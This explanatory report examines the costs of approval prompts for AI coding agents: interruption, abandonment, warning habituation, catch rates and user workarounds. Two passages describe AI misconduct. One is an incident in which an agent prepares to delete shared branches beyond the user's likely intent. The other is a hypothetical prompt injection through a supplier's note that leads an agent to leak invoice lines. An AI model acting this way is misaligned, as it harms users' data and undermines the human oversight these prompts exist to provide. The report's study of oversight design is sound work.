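Articles about distraction often give a single, much larger number for every interruption. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which summarises a Forbes story, puts the time needed "to fully regain focus" at over 23 minutes and credits the university's Gloria Mark. Mark also led the email experiment, which does not include that figure.

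Mark described the measurement behind the number in an interview with Gallup. Her team followed 36 office workers, including managers, financial analysts and software developers, for three days and timed everything they did. People resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they worked on about two other tasks.

The figure therefore measures the time until people went back to a task, including time spent on other useful work. It doesn't measure how long they took to concentrate once they were back. It also leaves out work they didn't resume that day, so the full average time away was longer.

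Treating 23 minutes as the recovery time for every approval leads to absurd results. With twelve approvals, the developer would lose more than four and a half hours of concentration, even if she answered every prompt in 15 seconds and went straight back to work. *Programmer Interrupted* cites a similar rule of thumb, that programmers need at least 15 minutes to get back into "the zone", and reports that programmers gave a similar figure in interviews. But interviews record how long programmers think they need, which may differ from how long they take.

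The 23-minute figure is more useful as a rough guide to user delay, because it measures how long people stay away from a task. Mark's office workers had no agents, and an alert might have brought them back sooner. Still, they were at work and meant to return, yet they stayed away for 23 minutes on average, which suggests that the ten minutes in the twelve-gate example is not pessimistic.

### Why a prompt costs less at a natural break

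In the middle of a task, people keep details in mind that they haven't written down, such as the next change they mean to make or the cases they have already checked. If they are interrupted, they may forget these details. According to Parnin and Rugaber, resuming is easier after finishing a subtask partly because there is less to remember.

People seem to look for these points when they can. In the logs that Iqbal and Horvitz collected, users who delayed responding to an email alert finished 1.17 paragraphs a minute before switching, up from 0.78 before the alert arrived. Mark told Gallup that people who sat near their closest collaborators could hear when a collaborator reached a break, and waited until then to interrupt. These workers were interrupted more often than people whose collaborators sat far away, but they also worked longer on one project before switching.

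An approval notification in the corner of the screen lets a user finish her paragraph before responding, while one that takes over the screen interrupts her immediately. The harness can't easily choose a better moment because it can detect when the agent has finished a step, but usually not when the user has. A break in the agent's work is also a break for a user who is watching it, but not for one who is halfway through an email.

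Guo and colleagues tried to improve the timing, noting that browsing agents often stop to check with people at inappropriate moments. They sorted their 20 participants into four groups by how they supervised: some hardly ever stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some shared the work with the agent throughout, and some made brief corrections and handed control back. They then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful than agents without it.

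That is encouraging for people who stay at the screen. But the researchers excluded the group that rarely intervened from the training data, and those users are probably the most like someone who has left to do other work. The models also predict when a person will want to take control of the agent, which may have little to do with whether they are at a good stopping point in other work.

Even if a harness could detect the user's breaks, it shouldn't always wait for one, because the agent sits idle in the meantime. Holding the developer's prompt for five minutes costs about $4 in delay to the billing software, so it is worth doing only if it saves her more than four minutes. The laboratory results suggest that holding a prompt for a quick approval usually won't save that much. If the agent is updating documentation that nobody needs until next week, holding the prompt costs almost nothing,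 so even a small saving justifies it.

A request made right after she gives the agent its task, such as a request to approve its plan, avoids this trade-off because she hasn't started other work that it could interrupt.

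## Whether waiting makes people give up

So far the developer has always come back, answered the prompt and let the agent finish. She could also cancel the run and replace the library herself, let the session lapse, or stop using the agent. Abandonment means giving up a task or tool because of waiting or repeated prompts. A user who abandons a task loses the time she has put into it and the benefit of having it done. This can be a much greater loss than a delay.

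Hardly anyone has measured how often users give up on AI agents because of a wait. The evidence is much better for websites and chatbots, where waits are shorter. There is also some evidence from telephone queues and hospitals, where waits can be as long as an agent's wait for approval.

### Delays too short to notice

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes some of the most careful tests, in which Google slowed its own search engine. The servers delayed results by a fixed amount for one group of users and sent them to a control group at normal speed. The delay came before the server sent anything, after it sent the top of the page, or after it sent the sponsored links.

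| Added delay | When the pause came | Length of test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Before anything appeared | 4 weeks | None reported |
| 100 ms | Before anything appeared | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the top of the page | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 200 ms | After the sponsored links | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 ms | After the top of the page | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

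These effects are small. Users with the longest delay made about six fewer searches for every 1,000 they would otherwise have made. But the effect grew the longer people had the delay. Among people who had the 400-millisecond delay from the beginning, searches fell by 0.44% in the first three weeks and 0.74% in the next three. After Google removed the delay, the same people still searched 0.21% less, on average, over the following five weeks.

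Most of the users probably never noticed the delay. In *A Controlled User Study on Human Perception of Web Search Latency* (Arapakis, Bai and Cambazoglu, 2014), 12 people at Yahoo Labs ran searches with up to 1.75 seconds of added delay and said whether each one felt slow or normal. They couldn't reliably detect delays under half a second but nearly always noticed those over one second. In between, it depended on the speed they were used to. They noticed an extra 750 milliseconds about 82% of the time on Google, which was normally fast, but did no better than chance on Yahoo, which was slower and more variable.

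A 400-millisecond delay made searching very slightly less rewarding for Google's users, and they did very slightly less of it. They didn't get fed up and decide to leave. A developer who finds her agent stopped at a prompt is in a different position, because she knows that it stopped and why.

Delays of a second or two had larger effects. Bing's revenue per user fell by 4.3% when its pages were two seconds slower (Souders, 2010, *WPO*). *Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour in Mobile Web Search* (Arapakis, Park and Pielot, 2021) gives the same revenue loss but puts the delay at 1.5 seconds, and adds that searches per user fell by 1.8%.

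Yahoo's result comes closest to measuring abandonment, but accounts of it conflict. Souders reports that a 400-millisecond slowdown cut full-page traffic by 5–9%. The software developer Dries Buytaert writes in his blog post *Faster is better* that the same delay led 5–9% more people to click "back" before the page loaded. That second effect could be much smaller. If 2% of visitors normally clicked back, a 9% increase would bring that to only about 2.2%.

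### How well documented the Amazon figure is

The best-known number in this field is that every extra 100 milliseconds of delay cost Amazon 1% of its sales. It comes from Greg Linden, a former Amazon software engineer. *The Cost of Latency* quotes a 2006 blog post in which he described tests that delayed Amazon's pages in small steps, but the quoted passage gives no percentage. The percentage appears in *Make Data Useful*, the slides for a talk by Linden, as a single line with no method or data. *Amazon study*, an article by the software vendor Conductor, says he gave the talk to a data-mining class at Stanford.

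Later references to Amazon's 1% figure trace back to Linden. In a 2009 update to *new google study on speed in search*, Linden pointed readers to Buytaert's summary of the Amazon tests, but Buytaert had taken the figure from Linden. Arapakis, Park and Pielot then applied the 1% to Amazon's annual revenue and got a loss of $745 million. Michálek (2025), a web-performance consultant, points out that nobody outside Amazon has seen the sample size, the length of the test or the underlying data, and he asks his colleagues to stop citing the figure.

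Linden's slide also lists a 20% drop in Google's traffic from half a second of delay. *The Cost of Latency* explains that Google had shown some users in that test 30 results instead of 10, and the longer page took 0.9 seconds to generate instead of 0.4. When Google later added a 400-millisecond delay and changed nothing else, searches fell by 0.59%. The extra results may therefore have caused much of the 20% drop.

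Other sites' results don't support Amazon's figure as a general rule, even if it was right for Amazon. Souders reports that the shopping site Shopzilla's conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, rose by 7–12% when the site became five seconds faster. Michálek cites a Bing study and a test on the delivery site Talabat as better evidence. The last column of the table below assumes that each effect is proportional to the delay.

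| Site and change in speed | Reported effect | Effect per 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Talabat, 1.1 s faster | Revenue up 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Shopzilla, 5 s faster | Conversion rate up 7–12% | 0.14–0.24% |
| Bing, 2 s slower | Revenue per user down 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Bing, 100 ms faster | Revenue up 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 100 ms slower | Sales down 1% | 1% |

The highest figure is more than 30 times the lowest. Different measures and different years explain some of that gap, but builders still have no standard estimate of the loss per second of waiting that they could apply to an agent.

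### The one-second and ten-second limits

Designers often work from fixed limits instead. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, and one within a second doesn't break the user's train of thought. After about ten seconds, the user's attention drifts. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen popularised these limits, which draw on the response times Robert Miller proposed in 1968 for different kinds of exchange with a computer.

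In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) treat the one-second and ten-second limits as approximate regions where the experience changes, not as precise cutoffs. They describe Miller's work as an analysis of dialogue, in which a pause of around four seconds can break the continuity of the conversation.

The mobile-search study by Arapakis and colleagues gives the ten-second limit some support. Thirty people tried five search sites on their own phones, with a different delay on each, believing they were judging the quality of the results. Their ratings didn't differ significantly for delays up to about four to six seconds, but fell at the longest delay, which was 8.7 seconds for half the group and 13 seconds for the other half. The researchers put the limit of tolerance at 7–10 seconds. Warning half the participants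 to expect a poor connection made no significant difference to the ratings.

Ten seconds is a limit on users' attention, but users who stop paying attention can still return. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so many users are well past that limit before any approval gate stops the agent.

### Chatbot users who stop asking

Chatbot users wait longer than search engine users, and chat logs show whether the user carried on. Hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, so simply comparing slow and fast answers would be misleading. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore compares each answer's speed with what was typical for the same model and amount of text. It also makes estimates using only the slowdowns caused by congestion at the model's provider, which have little to do with what any one user asked.

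The main data came from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. In 324,029 conversations, the median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers, and 23.1% of visitors asked a second question. Each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion alone was similar but much less precise.

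| Conversations, ordered by slowness | Median wait | Share asking a second question, compared with the fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the fastest eight tenths | Up to 40 s | Within half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 s | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 s | 3.6 points lower |

Most visitors tolerated moderate waits, and the loss came almost entirely from the slowest fifth of conversations. Slow answers had no clear effect on whether visitors came back within a week, so the lingering effect Google found didn't show up here.

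In everyday use of ChatGPT, people seemed less patient. Chen and colleagues analysed almost 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. The median reply took six seconds. When congestion made a reply roughly 2.7 times as slow as usual, the chance of another message fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39.2%. Most of the loss came early. Going from the fastest tenth of replies to the next tenth cut the chance of another message by 1.4 points, and the slowest tenth was only 0.8 points below that. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but the researchers found none for the GPT-4 class when they looked at congestion alone.

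A user who stops asking hasn't necessarily given up, since the last answer may have been all she needed. But congestion at a provider slows replies without making them more complete, so the extra users who stopped after a slow reply probably include some who would have gained from continuing.

### When slower answers seem better

Tan and colleagues had 240 people in the United States complete three writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Once an answer began, it appeared at the same pace for everyone. The delay did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.1 among those who waited 9 or 20 seconds. The two-second group also rated the answers slightly less useful than the nine-second group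 did.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time for something productive, such as planning their next question.

This is good evidence about how people judge an answer, but it can't show whether waiting makes them give up. The researchers paid participants to complete the study, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary users don't have. The analysis also covers only people who finished, so it leaves out anyone who quit because of the delays.

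The votes in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that people give credit for work they can see, rather than for how long it takes. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer, which usually filled the screen in about 0.3 seconds. The same text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when visitors watched it appear gradually, and 29% when it appeared at once. But among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones won no more often. An agent waiting for approval has no work to show, and a user who learns that it waited two hours for her is unlikely to think it was deliberating.

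People tolerate much shorter waits in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a shop clerk. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters gave no sign that they were preparing a reply, people were significantly less willing to talk again to those that took 6.5 seconds than to those that took 1.5. Asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 picked one of the slowest, while nine picked one of the fastest.

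The researchers also had some characters fill the silence by touching their chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see". This made replies seem quicker, but it didn't significantly raise people's willingness to talk to the character again. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating. A status message at an approval gate might also make the wait feel shorter without making the user more likely to stay. The study measured willingness with a questionnaire, which is weaker evidence than behaviour because nobody had to decide whether to come back.

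### How to measure patience

When an approval gate lasts minutes or hours, the user is more like someone in a queue. Chen and colleagues cite a call-centre study by Akşin and colleagues and an emergency-department study by Batt and Terwiesch, in both of which longer waits led people to leave before being served.

A patience curve, S(t), gives the share of people who would still be waiting after time t if nobody had served them by then. It starts at 100% and can only fall.

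Estimating it takes some care, because people who get a quick answer never reveal how long they would have waited. Suppose 100 people call a helpline. During the first minute 10 hang up, and at the end of it staff answer 50 of the remaining 90. During the second minute 10 of the 40 still on the line hang up. Only 20 of the 100 callers hung up, which suggests that 80% are willing to wait two minutes. But the second minute tested only 40 people, and a quarter of them left. So

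S(1 minute) = 90/100 = 90%

S(2 minutes) = 90% × 30/40 = 67.5%

If staff had answered nobody, about a third of the callers would have hung up within two minutes, rather than a fifth. This calculation assumes that the callers who got an answer were as patient as those who didn't, which could be wrong if, for example, staff took the most urgent calls first.

When users give up matters as much as how many do. In a hypothetical example, two groups of users are waiting for a security colleague to approve a download. Users in the first group start giving up immediately, while those in the second are patient but need the result within the hour.

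| | Still waiting after 5 min | After 30 min | After 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient users | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Users with a deadline | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Suppose the colleague answers 80% of requests after 5 minutes and the rest after two hours, an average wait of 28 minutes. To find the share of users who give up, we multiply the share of requests with each wait by the share of users who would give up before then, and add the results. Among the impatient users, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26% give up. Among the users with a deadline, 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 90% = 18% give up.

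If the colleague instead answered every request after exactly 30 minutes, the average wait would hardly change. But 40% of the impatient users would give up, and only 5% of those with a deadline would. A company that tracked only the average wait would see almost no difference between the two ways of working, although one is much better for each group.

Chen and colleagues found both patterns in their chatbot data. On compar:IA, most of the loss came from the longest waits, as it does in queues, while in WildChat it came mostly when replies were no longer very fast. These users already had their answer and were deciding whether to ask for another, so the data don't show how long people will wait for an answer before giving up. But they suggest that a patience curve measured on one product may not apply to another.

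### What carries over to approval gates

The web experiments can't be used to estimate how many people would give up at an approval gate. A two-hour gate is 18,000 times as long as the longest delay Google tested, and scaling the losses in proportion to the delay gives implausible results. On that basis, Google would lose all its searches with an extra 68 seconds of delay, and Amazon would lose all its sales with an extra ten seconds.

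People probably use AI agents less when the agents get slower, as they did with search and chatbots. In Google's case, people kept searching less even after the delay ended. A developer who often returns to find her agent stalled may start giving it fewer tasks, even if she never cancels one midway. A company that looked only at cancelled tasks would miss this decline.

Queues are a reasonable comparison when someone else has to approve. A developer waiting for a security colleague is like a caller on hold, because she can't speed up the answer and can only wait or leave. But leaving is probably harder for her than for someone searching the web, who can type the same words into another site. She would have to complete a half-finished change in the billing software by hand or undo it. That should make her more patient, though a customer whose invoices are failing may push her to take over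 sooner.

The comparison is much weaker when the developer is her own approver, because she can end the wait at any time by answering. If she gives up anyway, she may be tired of answering prompts or doubt that the agent will finish without a dozen more. She may also forget the request, in which case the wait doesn't test her patience. Some frustrated users keep the agent but switch off its prompts, so a count of abandoned tasks wouldn't include them.

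The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which had Claude sort the reasons users interrupted Claude Code on 500,000 occasions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases, the reason was that the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive". New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If the 17% applied equally to both groups, users would interrupt about 1% of all turns for this reason.

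That is at most an indirect sign that waiting makes people give up. The category combines slowness with doing too much, which is a different complaint. Many people who interrupt an agent give it a new instruction and carry on, and in another 7% of cases they stopped it because they already had enough help to proceed on their own. The interruptions also happened while Claude was working. Someone who gives up at an approval prompt has no running work to interrupt, so they would more likely refuse the action or close the session, which these figures wouldn't count.

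No company or research group appears to have published the share of agent tasks that users abandon at an approval prompt, or data on how long people wait at one before giving up. It is also unknown whether users who get more prompts give the agent less work in the following weeks. The coding logs that Zhu and colleagues released can't be used to answer these questions because they omit approval events.

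To find out whether waiting makes people give up, a company that makes an agent could record when each prompt appears and whether the user allows the action, refuses it, cancels the task or never returns. "Never returns" needs a cutoff, since at least one developer in the public logs came back to a session after 31 days. To separate the effect of requiring approval from the difficulty of the task, the company could run a randomized experiment, as Google did with its search results. It would choose a kind of action that is safe with or without approval, require approval for it from a random half of users, and compare how many tasks each half finishes and how many new ones they start over the next few weeks.

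## Why repeated prompts stop being read

A developer who regularly uses an agent will see many approval prompts, nearly all for harmless commands. She probably reads the first few closely, but by the fortieth she may click "allow" because that was the right answer the previous thirty-nine times. This fading of attention to a repeated message is called habituation.

Once she gets used to the prompts and stops reading them, she spends less time on each one, but most of the delay comes from the times she is away. The approval step therefore holds up the billing software almost as long as it would if she read carefully, but it prevents much less harm.

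### How attention fades

For a long time, researchers mostly inferred habituation from behaviour, according to *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016). They saw people ignore warnings and put it down to repetition. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured attention more directly, by scanning people's brain activity and tracking their eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings recovered at least partly between one day and the next, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

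The theory behind the study explains both results. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. They unconsciously compare each later warning with that model, and if the two are similar, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. The model weakens after a day without warnings, so the next warning seems a little less familiar. Because the comparison is unconscious, a developer may not be able to prevent habituation by resolving to be careful.

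The researchers also tested warnings that changed their appearance, with a symbol, a red background or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. People habituated to these more slowly, and *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the advantage lasted all five days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded the standard permission warnings much less by the end, but the decline was far smaller for the changing ones. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes in appearance led people to notice and heed warnings 20% more of the time.

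Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans, in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response. A request to delete customer records should therefore probably not look like a message that an agent has finished its tests.

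Vance and colleagues summarise two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. In the first, participants saw a dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. An agent's prompts are similar, because they show a familiar box containing a command that is occasionally dangerous.

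### Warnings that people do heed

Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts with browser security warnings, and write that people click through more than 90% of one common kind without reading them. Some laboratory studies of older browsers found similar rates, but people heeded warnings more often in ordinary use. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) uses data on 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

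| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm a secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded the warning in five of the six cases. The exception was Chrome's connection warning, which users clicked through more than twice as often as Firefox's.

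Chrome showed its connection warning on every visit to a site, while Firefox saved the user's decision. This difference is a likelier explanation for Chrome's higher click-through rate than the number of clicks required, which was three in Firefox and one in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the clicks explain it, because Chrome's warnings about malicious and fake sites took more clicks than Firefox's, yet users got past them more often. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%. The repeated warnings may also have worn down Chrome users' attention.

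Differences within Chrome fit that explanation. The most common connection error accounted for 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired security certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through those 57% of the time, half of them within 2.7 seconds. This is only a correlation across a few types of error, and people may have had good reasons to treat them differently.

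Google later redesigned the connection warning with plainer text, a bright button for going back and a less visible way to continue. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report that the share of warnings users heeded rose from 37% to 62% after the release. Users' understanding remained poor, so the design seems to have worked mainly by steering them towards the safe choice.

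An approval prompt can't rely on the same approach. Nearly all the warnings about malicious and fake sites were correct, so a user who always turned back would almost always be right. Connection warnings were more often false alarms, for example when a site's owner had misconfigured it. Most agent actions that need approval are harmless, so a prompt that steers the developer towards refusing would mostly block work she wants done.

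### Prompts where the usual answer is yes

Permission requests on phones and computers are closer to approval gates, because people usually have good reason to accept them. When *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) was published, just before installing an app Android listed all the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In the paper's survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

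The researchers also watched 24 participants install an app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions to them. Four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it volunteered that they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so participants had had many chances to get used to it.

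Reading the list wouldn't have helped everyone. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three survey questions about what permissions allow got them all right. But a minority paid attention at least some of the time, since a fifth of the participants in the observed study could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

Windows Vista asked for approval whenever a program tried to make a change that affected the whole system. *User Account Control*, a 2008 blog post by Microsoft's Ben Fathi, reported that people with full control of a home computer approved 89% of these prompts in the original version and 91% after a major update. Microsoft worried that they were responding out of habit. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

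83% of test participants could explain the prompt when it showed where a file came from and had a clearer question. That is a large improvement, but the tests were in-house and didn't measure how people would respond to the same prompts after a few months. Microsoft also wanted to show fewer prompts. The share of sessions with at least one had already fallen from 50% to 33%, largely because software makers had stopped requesting privileges their programs didn't need.

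### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

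When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate can't distinguish a careful user from a careless one. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved everything would approve 100%, a difference too small to detect in real data. If the approval rate is 97%, users must be refusing many commands for reasons other than danger, such as disliking the agent's approach.

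The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half in about five months, which is consistent with growing habituation. But the agent may have improved and proposed fewer unwanted commands. Some users had also moved to the new automated reviewer by August, and those who kept the prompts may have been different to begin with.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single commands, so they evidently don't approve everything they're shown. Plans appear much less often than commands, and they describe the work in terms users can judge without interpreting shell code. But a user may reject a plan simply because they want a different library, for example, so the 39% shows that users engage with plans but doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

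### One dangerous command in the middle of a session

To find out whether people read prompts, researchers need to know which ones should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

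Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. A single request to rework login code can trigger dozens of prompts, so a developer who approves commands by hand could see 50 within an afternoon.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain how well the figure applies to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they presumably wanted to finish the session. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that such differences matter. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In two such studies, 55% to 80% of people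 clicked through a Firefox connection warning, while users in the field clicked through a very similar one 33% of the time. Developers guarding their own code might therefore catch considerably more than 13.6%.

The command was probably also easier to catch because the testers knew that someone was watching and because it was plainly dangerous. Real mistakes can look much more like the work the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent prepared to delete them from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A developer who read that command carefully might still approve it.

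The fall from 17% to 5% fits the habituation research, but the two figures come from different people. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether any individual became less careful. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach fifty prompts before the planted command appeared. The brain-imaging study avoids this problem because it followed the same people for a week, though it measured attention rather than decisions about code.

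Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the test to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default, and that reviewer blocked far more of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What better information does

Users cannot recognise some dangerous actions from the usual prompt. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions, copies individual invoice lines into a file, and then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so the user cannot see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

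*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better prompt helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each saw one of four screens and judged 12 requests, six of which were malicious. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

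| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, and decisions took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it better probably helped too, since people decided about five seconds faster than with the log, but the evidence that it prevented unsafe approvals is weak. After adjustment, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved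 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

People also found the two fuller screens much more tiring and refused more of the legitimate requests when using them. A screen that made people suspicious of everything would also reduce unsafe approvals, so the second-to-last column is a better measure of how well they judged requests.

Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different requests and took place under different conditions. Reviewing was the volunteers' only task, it ended after 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A developer who has seen 500 harmless requests in a row may stop reading the statement of combined effect, however clear it is.

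### What one catch costs

The catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, determines how much a user pays for each one. If a share d of prompts is dangerous, each prompt takes time t to review, and the reviewer catches a share c of the dangerous ones, then

reviewer time per catch = t ÷ (d × c)

Suppose reviewing a prompt takes 10 seconds and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous action would spend 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, for each one stopped, while a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them would spend about 20 hours.

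The same formula gives the user delay per catch if t is the whole wait. The last column below uses the average wait of 190.5 seconds from the invented twelve-gate example. The delay includes the reviewer's time, so adding the two columns would count that time twice.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Reviewer time per catch | User delay per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 2.8 h | 53 h |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 16 h | 311 h |
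| All testers | 13.6% | 20 h | 389 h |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 56 h | 1,058 h |

Someone who approves by reflex will spend less than ten seconds on each prompt. If people decided in two seconds and still matched the testers' average catch rate, the reviewer time per catch would fall from 20 hours to about 4, but the user delay would fall by only about 4%, to 373 hours.

These figures depend heavily on how rare dangerous prompts are. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, all the times in the table are ten times as long. An agent that reads unfamiliar websites all day probably proposes more dangerous actions than one that edits documentation, so the same reviewer could be worthwhile for the first agent but not the second.

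Better information helps people stop more dangerous actions, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the time they spend for each one stopped. If the results from Hossain and colleagues' volunteers held when one request in 1,000 was dangerous, and the median times were close to the averages, people would spend about 10 hours per dangerous action stopped with the short description and about 12 with the combined effect. For every 1,000 prompts, showing the combined effect would take an extra 4.7 hours and stop an extra 0.31 dangerous actions, or about 15 hours for each additional one. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests, each of which could hold up a task. That may be worth it for payments or a customer database, but hardly for routine downloads.

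Removing harmless prompts reduces the time spent per catch much more. If a harness could drop nine-tenths of the prompts without dropping any dangerous ones, a perfect reviewer taking ten seconds a prompt would spend about 17 minutes per catch, and one who caught 13.6% would spend about two hours instead of 20. The catch rate would probably rise too, because users would see fewer prompts and have more reason to take each one seriously. Users who are tired of prompts often turn on settings that allow whole classes of commands instead, which lets dangerous commands through as well.

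## How users avoid prompts, and what happens when prompts go

A developer who is tired of approving downloads can stop her agent's prompts, usually by changing a setting. A workaround, meaning a change of settings or habits that avoids approval prompts, removes the delay and interruptions along with whatever protection the prompts gave.

### Why patience with security runs out

Researchers studied workarounds long before AI agents, mostly by asking office workers about passwords and file access. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They argue that each security task takes time and effort away from an employee's main work, so she weighs that effort against the benefit to herself and the company. The effort adds up across tasks, and the amount she will put up with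 before her compliance declines is her compliance budget.

In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists delay and the effort of restarting a task among the things employees weigh, and adds that the burden they perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure. The developer's fortieth prompt of the day takes the same ten seconds as the first, but she may respond to it by opening the settings page. If so, prompts about harmless downloads use up patience that she will need for a prompt about deleting customer records.

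A larger study at an energy company shows how waiting leads to workarounds. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, analysed interviews with 126 employees and surveyed 1,256. One survey question described a group that had to share restricted files before a deadline, but some members lacked access, which took about a week to get. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the files to the whole group. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option. In their comments, most described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the harm from a security breach as only possible. A developer whose approver is out until Monday faces much the same choice between delaying work and bypassing a security control.

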